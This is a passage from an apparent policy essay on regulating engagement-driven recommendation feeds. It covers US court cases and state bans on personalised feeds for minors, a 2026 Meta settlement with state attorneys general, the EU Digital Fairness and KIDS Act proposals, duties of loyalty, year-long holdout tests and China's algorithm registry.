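Platforms often claim protection under both Section 230 and the First Amendment. The two claims can be compatible, since a newspaper's letters page is both the editor's selection and other people's words. A plaintiff who uses *Anderson* to get past Section 230 may still lose on the First Amendment. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable for the book's contents.

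YouTube used a similar argument when it asked Judge Kuhl to overturn the Los Angeles verdict. Its lawyers wrote that Kaley "directly targeted speech" by attacking likes, notifications and curated feeds. If the appeal court agrees about curated feeds, the verdict could remain a precedent for lawsuits over autoplay but be of little use in those over ranking.

### State bans on personalised feeds for minors

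California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both passed in 2024, forbid platforms from giving people under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. A feed generally meets the definition if it recommends, selects or ranks users' posts based on information associated with the person or their device, whether or not there is evidence that it is addictive.

The exceptions include posts from accounts or groups the person follows, search terms that the service does not keep linked to the person, and privacy and accessibility settings. A service may also use other information that does not stay linked to the person and does not concern what they have viewed or reacted to before. California exempts services whose users interact only through purchases or reviews.

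Suppose a 15-year-old's parents have not given consent. The platform could offer some feeds and not others.

| Feed | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Newest posts from accounts the teenager follows | Yes |
| The most popular videos, the same for everyone | Yes |
| Videos like the last three the teenager watched | No |
| Videos the teenager is predicted to rate highly in a survey | No |

The third row shows an advantage over the DSA, which is unclear about a feed that starts afresh at every visit. The fourth shows a drawback. These laws restrict the information a platform may use, but not the goal of its ranking. If a feed learns from a teenager's past behaviour, it is illegal whether it is built to satisfy the teenager's considered wishes or to keep the teenager watching. A platform could still show every teenager the posts that draw the most angry comments nationwide.

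Drawing the line this way lets officials check what data a ranking uses without judging which posts are good for children, a judgement that would be more likely to violate the First Amendment. But it is uncertain how much a feed without personalisation would help children. The 2020 experiment with a chronological feed on Facebook gave mixed results, and all the participants were adults.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law. In September 2025 the federal appeals court in San Francisco let the ban on personalised feeds stand. It held that whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works, so NetChoice could not argue the point on behalf of all its members. The court blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. Meta, Google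 and TikTok filed their own lawsuits that November, which raise the question of whether their particular feeds are expressive.

Until the end of 2026, California's ban protects only users whom a platform actually knows to be minors. From 1 January 2027, platforms must reasonably determine that a user is an adult before offering a personalised feed without parental consent. Adults may then have to prove their age to keep their personalised feeds.

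New York's ban takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. Attorney General Letitia James published a draft in September 2025. Under the draft, the ban would apply to services where users spend at least a fifth of their time on the feeds it covers.

### What the states won from Meta

Lawsuits have so far changed Meta's services for more teenagers than these bans have reached. On 18 August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey began a trial against Meta before Judge Gonzalez Rogers. Eight days later, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The judge approved the agreement within hours (WNYC, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety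 trial*).

Under Meta's settlement, users under 18 will by default be limited to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and neither app will work for them between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions. Meta must also hide like counts from minors and offer them a feed that is not personalised. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that an independent auditor will have broad access to information and may take concerns to the attorneys general.

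Meta has agreed to terms that the states might not have been able to impose. The judge ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred claims over the lack of time limits, and the appeals court had blocked California's rule on like counts.

The published terms set no objective for Meta's ranking, so Meta can keep ranking for engagement during the two hours. The privacy organisation EPIC points out that teenagers will have to choose the non-personalised feed themselves unless a parent makes it the default. Few are likely to do so. EPIC also notes that most of the requirements resemble existing state laws or features that Meta already claimed to offer.

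Judge Gonzalez Rogers also had doubts. She asked about ways to get around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents cannot or will not supervise their accounts, but said she would not prolong the litigation "for a tweak", according to Daily Journal.

Teenagers who reach the limit can also open another app. Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. This would benefit Meta, but the request is reasonable, since people in the 2020 experiment who spent less time on Facebook spent more time on those two services. If other platforms accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour and its overnight block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

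Florida and New Mexico stayed out of the settlement. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the money "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. Even the maximum, spread over ten years, would cost Meta less than 1 per cent of its 2025 revenue each year.

The lawsuits have also forced companies to hand over documents. Previously, the public depended largely on leaks such as Frances Haugen's for evidence of how Facebook chose its ranking. The states used internal evidence to accuse Adam Mosseri, now the head of Instagram, of publicly promoting a "Take a Break" reminder that very few teenagers used. But the settlement ended the trial after eight days, before a jury could decide what the evidence proved.

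Adults gain almost nothing from these lawsuits and laws. The settlement's limits and the state bans apply only to minors, and an adult who regrets time spent on Instagram has not suffered the kind of injury that negligence law usually compensates. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost the average user about $80 a year, which is too little for a lawyer to take the case. Across all American users and several companies' apps, though, the yearly total is more than Meta will pay the states in ten years.

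## Proposed duties: off switches, safe defaults and loyalty to users

The American lawsuits and state bans do little for adults who regret their time online. Four proposals, two from the European Commission and two from researchers, would do more for at least some of them.

| Proposal | What it would require | Who would check | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Fairness Act | A way to turn off features such as autoplay | National consumer authorities and the Commission | Few people use the switch |
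| EU KIDS Act | Safer design for everyone not shown to be an adult | The regulators that enforce the DSA | Engagement still dominates the ranking |
| Duty of loyalty | No design or use of data against users' best interests | Courts and regulators | Judges read the duty narrowly or cannot settle what users' interests are |
| *Better Feeds* | Ranking for long-term value, published metrics and year-long tests | Independent auditors | Companies choose flattering metrics |

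### An off switch for autoplay and endless scrolling

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 to replace the EU's 2005 law on unfair commercial practices. It had proposed the KIDS Act eight weeks earlier. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes the two proposals as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on them.

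Article 17 of the draft Digital Fairness Act covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, infinite scrolling, streaks that reward daily visits, and some interactions with AI. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a press report on the draft, also lists notifications unrelated to the user's own activity. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that companies would mostly have to give people an off switch for such features.

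The proposal also clarifies that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). People who scroll through a free app rarely buy anything from it, so a law that covered only purchases would not cover most of a feed's effects on them.

The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. It rejected the idea in its impact assessment, partly because it feared disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Yet in the Commission's consultation, 58 per cent of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations usually care about the subject already, so it does not show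 what Europeans in general want. But it weakens the claim that consumers would resent the change.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows why the choice of default matters. Suppose every user is like Dana, who watches 6 videos per visit and gains 9 with autoplay off, but watches 11 and gains 4 with it on. The shares of people who change the setting are invented.

| Rule | Share with autoplay on | Average benefit | Average videos per visit |
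|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | 100% | 4 | 11 |
| Off switch that 2% use | 98% | 4.1 | 10.9 |
| Off by default, and 20% turn it on | 20% | 8 | 7 |

The default helps users far more than the off switch does. It also cuts viewing by more than a third, so the Commission's worry about business models was realistic. Whether that justifies rejecting the default depends on how much protection a business model built on unwanted viewing deserves.

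Domínguez de Olazábal compares the off switch to cookie banners. Companies made consent requests difficult to get through, and people's irritation then became an argument for weakening privacy law. The proposal offers some protection against this by banning repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and Article 29 forbids interface designs that undermine the new rules. These bans would probably cover Meta's practice of putting Dutch users back on the profiled feed, but they would not help someone who never looks for the switch.

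ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects to the whole category. It says that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could include books and television. Its objection to the word "addiction" is fair, but an off switch can be justified without a diagnosis. Allcott and colleagues found people willing to pay for a tool that limited their own use. Books also differ from autoplay because the reader has to choose to start the next one.

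According to the impact assessment, the whole act would prevent 13.7 billion euros of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time, while compliance would cost businesses 678 million euros a year. The ratio of about 20 to 1 is not decisive, because it covers everything from influencer marketing to subscriptions. Putting a price on lost time also requires deciding which hours people regret. The advertising revenue that platforms lose when people leave sooner is separate from the cost of compliance.

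National authorities would enforce most of the act. The Commission could take on infringements widespread across the EU, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. Officials could easily check that a switch exists and stays off, but would find it harder to deal with whatever replaces autoplay. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, trace addictive design to the incentives of businesses that depend on engagement, and a switch leaves those incentives unchanged.

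### Whether the switch covers the ranking

During its consultation, the Commission gave recommender systems "steered to increase the consumer's engagement" as an example of addictive design, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. But Domínguez de Olazábal and the press reports don't include personalised recommendation among the features they list under Article 17. An adult could therefore turn off autoplay and still be shown the video that a model predicts is most likely to keep them watching.

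The proposal leaves two ways to regulate how a platform ranks content. The Commission could use its power to update the rules in Article 17, if that power extends to a feature as central as recommendation. Or a regulator could rely on Article 10, which bans interfaces that manipulate consumers or "materially distort" their economic behaviour. Continuing to scroll would count as a transactional decision, so a ranking tuned to exploit impulse might distort that decision. A platform would reply that Article 10 covers the design of the interface, whereas a ranking only chooses what appears there. Parliament could remove the uncertainty by adding a sentence to the proposal.

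The gap matters less on Facebook or TikTok, which the DSA already requires to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. The DSA doesn't require smaller services to offer one, and Article 17 as described would not either.

### Safer defaults for minors

The KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September 2026, treats profiling in a feed as a danger to children. It would stop people under 15 from opening their own accounts on social networks and video platforms that pose a risk to them. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, lists what would make a service risky:

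- livestreaming to an open audience
- contact with strangers
- recommendations based on profiling
- recommendations, or suggested contacts, from beyond the accounts a person follows
- design that encourages heavy use

Any one of these features triggers the age limit, and Dreyer notes that every large platform has at least one. An existing platform gains nothing until it has removed all five, so the limit gives it little reason to improve its ranking. If Instagram gave up profiling but kept livestreaming, it would still have to turn away 14-year-olds. A new service could accept them if it showed only posts from followed accounts and had no livestreams, contact with strangers or tricks to prolong visits. The limit could encourage companies to build such a service.

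Parents could open a restricted account for a child of 13 or 14, with a daily limit of one hour that they could shorten but not lengthen. Children under 13 could use only video services designed for them, through a parent's account and with recommendations and search switched off. The account limit wouldn't cover watching without an account, which YouTube allows, but the general design rules would still apply.

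Those design rules matter more to the ranking. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that they cover recommender systems, addictive design and settings, and that they turn parts of the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors into binding law. The guidelines asked platforms to adapt their recommenders to reduce children's exposure to harmful content. Article 9 would forbid social media and video platforms from operating in ways likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, including autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks. Commission officials have said that the law would also forbid ranking children's feeds by engagement alone.

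The word "alone" could make that last rule easy to satisfy. In the earlier example from TikTok, the breakup video scored 6.5 points and the cycling clip 4.9. The platform could add a prediction of whether a 15-year-old viewer would say each video was worth watching, at 70 per cent for the cycling clip and 40 per cent for the breakup video. With a weight of 1, this prediction would raise the cycling clip to 5.6 and the breakup video to 6.9. The platform would no longer be ranking by engagement alone, but the breakup video would still come first. The cycling clip moves ahead only when the weight exceeds about 5.3. A regulator would have to see the weights, or test the feed, to know whether the prediction changed the ranking.

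The regulators that enforce the DSA would check compliance on social networks and video platforms. They would also take on the problem of establishing users' ages, because a platform would have to apply the design rules to every user unless it had established that the person was over 18. Adults who refused to prove their age would get a feed built for teenagers, without endless scrolling, and those who prefer such a feed would have a reason not to prove it. For these adults, the KIDS Act would introduce the safe default that the Commission rejected in the Digital Fairness Act.

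### Why a platform might owe its users loyalty

Rules about autoplay or profiling name a feature in advance. A duty of loyalty would instead forbid a company to act against the people who rely on it, by whatever means. The idea comes from the law of fiduciaries, people such as doctors, lawyers and trustees who must put a client's interests ahead of their own within the relationship. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, extended it to online companies in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). The argument runs roughly as follows:

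1. Doctors and lawyers learn sensitive facts about their clients. They know much more than their clients do about the service, and clients cannot easily check their work.
2. They also present themselves as trustworthy, and clients depend on them. For these reasons, the law forbids them to use what they learn against their clients.
3. Large online companies collect sensitive facts about users, who know little about how the companies use them. Many people cannot easily do without the services, and the companies encourage users to trust them.
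4. The reasons for placing duties on doctors and lawyers therefore apply to these companies too, and the law should treat them as "information fiduciaries".

Balkin argues that a company's duties should match what users can reasonably expect of its service, so Facebook would owe its users less than a doctor owes patients. People expect a doctor to warn them about their diet, but they don't expect that of a social network, which they know sells advertising. At a minimum, a company may not win people's trust and then use their data to manipulate or betray them.

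The comparison also matters for constitutional reasons. A state can punish a lawyer for revealing a client's secret without violating the First Amendment, because the lawyer is serving a client and not addressing the public. If platforms have a similar relationship with users, the government would have more room to regulate what they do with users' data. Courts have not accepted this argument for feeds, and after *Moody v. NetChoice* a platform would argue that choosing posts is editorial speech.

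The fourth step is the most open to objection. A patient usually pays the doctor, directly or through an insurer, and has to describe symptoms to get treatment. Dana pays nothing for a video app, and it could play her videos without recording how long she lingered on one about a stranger's breakup. These differences could mean that her relationship with the app is too unlike a patient's with a doctor to justify a fiduciary duty, or that she needs more protection than a patient does.

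Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, also law professors, rely less on the comparison with the professions. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), they argue that a company should owe people loyalty because of the power it gains when they expose their data and online lives to it. They would bar the company from processing data or designing products in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. Their later essay *Legislating Data Loyalty* (2022) proposes a general duty backed by more specific ones on data collection, personalisation, gatekeeping, persuasion and mediation between users. A legislature could, for example, supplement the general duty with a rule against personalising a feed by exploiting a known compulsion.

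Richards and Hartzog's duty is broader than Balkin's minimum because it could cover ordinary ranking designs that predictably work against users, as well as betrayal. It also leaves judges much more to decide.

### Shareholders and the business model

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen of Columbia Law School argued against treating online platforms as fiduciaries of their users in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Facebook is incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Almost all its revenue comes from advertising, and it earns more when users stay longer and reveal more about themselves. Khan and Pozen ask how the company can be loyal to both users and shareholders if users would be better off spending less time on it.

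Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors have no duty to make money by breaking the law. If a statute required loyalty to users, shareholders would be entitled only to the profits left after the company complied, as they are under pollution and labour laws. Andrew Tuch argued similarly in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) that investment firms already owe duties to clients while their directors answer to shareholders, and that corporate law accommodates both.

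This resolves the legal contradiction but doesn't remove the incentive, because a manager who accepts that the statute comes first will still look for the cheapest way to obey it. Facebook's executives were open to a correction that reduced false content, provided it didn't materially reduce their engagement metric. Under a loyalty statute, they could have treated the vaguer parts of the law the same way, and a user would have had to prove that they had broken the law.

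The other main objection is that the duty would not change the business model. If it forbids only betrayals that users would not expect, it permits the everyday tracking and ranking for engagement that Khan and Pozen consider the real problem. A company could even advertise itself as a fiduciary. Khan and Pozen would prefer lawmakers to consider structural remedies, such as stronger competition law and limits on the business model, and they fear that the promise of loyalty would reduce demand for such remedies.

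Defenders of fiduciary duties answer that lawmakers can use competition law as well. Balkin wanted both and argued that companies might have to change how they make money. Richards and Hartzog's wording could make some engagement-based ranking unlawful. But Meta would fight a stronger duty harder in Congress and in court, and legislators may settle for the weak version that Khan and Pozen warned about.

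### One ranking decision under a duty of loyalty

Dana's dripping tap is a fair test because it involves nothing shocking. She would watch the padded series for nine minutes and the short tutorial for four, but she is twice as likely to rate the tutorial highly. If the app shows one advertisement for every three minutes of viewing, she will see three with the series and one with the tutorial. The tutorial would rank first if the company gave predicted ratings a weight of 13, but it chooses a weight of 10, which puts the series first.

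Dana probably has no case under the weakest version of the duty, which is in the Data Care Act, a bill that Senator Brian Schatz first introduced in 2018. The bill would forbid a company to use data for its own benefit and to the user's detriment only if this caused foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or was unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. Five minutes of padding meet neither condition.

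Richards and Hartzog's duty looks more promising for Dana. The company's own model predicts that the tutorial suits her better, but the company earns more from the series. The company could reply that she was free to pick the tutorial from further down the list, or that it didn't know what she wanted. The second defence is strong because predicted ratings are poor guides to a single person's reaction. A court would do better to examine the choice of weight, which affects millions of searches, than Dana's single search.

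The evidence would then be in the company's test records, and without them a judge would have to guess. If the weight of 13 raised ratings and a manager rejected it because it reduced viewing, the company put its revenue ahead of its users' stated wishes. But 10 was the loyal choice if the weight of 13 also made people abandon their repairs because the short tutorials left out a step.

The breakup videos are a harder case because Dana watches them to the end and says she would like some, but may sleep badly afterwards. Her behaviour, her answers and her well-being support different decisions about what to show her, and the phrase "best interests" doesn't settle which should prevail. A court could avoid most of this problem by limiting the duty to conflicts of interest. It would ask whether the company knowingly gave up a benefit to users to earn more for itself, and leave honest disagreements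 about what is good for Dana to the company. The duty would then not cover an app that harmed her through an honest mistake, which is the case Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

### Testing a ranking for a year

In 2025 the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Better Feeds*, a set of proposals by Moehring and colleagues. *Better Feeds* would require companies to produce evidence of their loyalty to users. Platforms would disclose the main data and weights in their rankings, how they measure long-term value, and the metrics by which they judge the teams that build the feed. Moehring and colleagues also want platforms to offer at least one feed designed for long-term user value and to give it to minors by default.

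The last disclosure could be the most revealing, because those metrics determine which weights the teams choose.

Their other main demand is long-term holdout tests, in which the company keeps a random group of users on an old ranking for a year or more while everyone else receives all the changes it launches. Comparing the two groups shows the combined effect of the changes after the novelty has worn off and people have had time to form habits or leave.

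Suppose a video app makes 50 changes in a year, each of which increases viewing in a two-week test. In January, the app sets aside 100,000 randomly chosen users who get none of the changes. In December, it compares them with 100,000 other users. These figures are invented.

| After a year | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| People still using the app | 90,000 | 84,000 |
| Minutes a day for each remaining user | 50 | 56 |
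| Total minutes a day | 4.50 million | 4.70 million |
| Remaining users who call their time well spent | 60% | 62% |
| Number of people this represents | 54,000 | 52,080 |

The company could truthfully announce that total viewing was up by 4.5 per cent and that its users were more satisfied. But 6,000 more people have left, and average satisfaction rose among those who remain because the less satisfied were more likely to leave. Of the original 100,000 users, fewer are still there and pleased with their time. The two-week tests would have missed this because hardly anyone had left by then.

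Even the last row doesn't prove that the new ranking is worse for people, because some of those who left may be happier without the app. The company would have to survey them too, which it can do by email, although few will answer. It also needs large samples. If it surveys 1,000 people in each group, chance could easily produce the two-point gap in the table, but with 20,000 in each, chance will rarely produce a gap of more than one percentage point.

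Holdout tests understate the harm from a new ranking when it also affects users who stay on the old one. If the new ranking rewards anger, for example, authors write angrier posts, and users on the old ranking see those posts too, which makes the two groups more alike. Comparing whole countries or regions would help, but the comparison would be cruder.

Holdout groups also have an ethical limit, because the people in them miss improvements as well as avoiding mistakes. When TikTok tested a safeguard against repetitive content, it withheld the safeguard from children. A company should give safety fixes to everyone at once and hold back only changes that may not benefit users.

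Independent auditors could verify that the company chose the group at random, kept it on the old ranking, and reported every planned measure. They are better suited to checking these facts than to judging whether a feed is "reasonable" or "loyal". The company could still define long-term value as retention and report a success whenever habit kept people coming back. Regulators could prevent this by specifying a few measures for every large platform, such as regretted time and sleep, and letting companies add their own. A bad result wouldn't oblige anyone to change the ranking, but it would give a court applying a duty of loyalty the record it lacked in Dana's case.

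### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced bills that resemble most of these ideas, but the United States still has no general federal law on recommendation algorithms.

| Bill | What it would require | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Data Care Act | Duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality | Introduced in 2018 and again in later years |
| Filter Bubble Transparency Act | A version of the feed that does not rely on inferences about the user | Passed the Senate in July 2024 as part of a larger package, which the House did not take up |
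| Kids Online Safety Act | Reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, and a way for them to opt out of personalised recommendations | In the same 2024 package; reintroduced in May 2025 |
| Kids Off Social Media Act | No personalised recommendations for users under 17, with some exceptions | Approved by a Senate committee in February 2025 |
| Algorithm Accountability Act | Reasonable care to prevent foreseeable injury or death from recommendations, with a right to sue | Introduced in November 2025 |

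The Senate passed the 2024 package by 91 votes to 3, but it did not become law. House Republican leaders worried about free speech, and civil liberties groups argued that a duty to prevent harm would lead platforms to hide lawful posts about subjects such as sexuality. That objection is weaker against the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, which would let people refuse a ranking and would not require anyone to define a harmful post.

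The Algorithm Accountability Act is the most direct response to the courts' disagreement over *Force* and *Anderson*, because it would remove Section 230 protection from platforms that breached the new duty. It would help the family of a child who died after a recommendation, but not an adult whose only harm was losing a great deal of time. Any of these bills that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

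### China's registry of algorithms

China has had binding rules on recommendation since 1 March 2022. Companies must offer either an option that doesn't target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn algorithmic recommendation off. If a user turns it off, the company must stop it at once. Users must also be able to select or delete the tags that a service uses to describe them, which goes further than the DSA's right to an unprofiled feed. The rules also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

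Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its purpose and the company's own assessment of its safety. The regulator published its first list of 30 algorithms in August 2022, including systems from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022), by Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du, found that companies gave officials much more information, including details about training data, than users could see in the brief public entries.

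The same rules require companies to uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", so a feed must serve the government's aims as well as the user's. Chinese users can refuse personalisation but cannot choose a ranking that favours posts the authorities dislike. This is the danger of letting officials define users' interests, and one reason to prefer duties that outsiders can check using data, defaults and test results.

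Fines under these rules range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, although China's data protection law allows far larger ones. In three weeks, Kuaishou's software agents found changes worth more than 100 million yuan a year, which is more than a thousand times the maximum fine under these rules.
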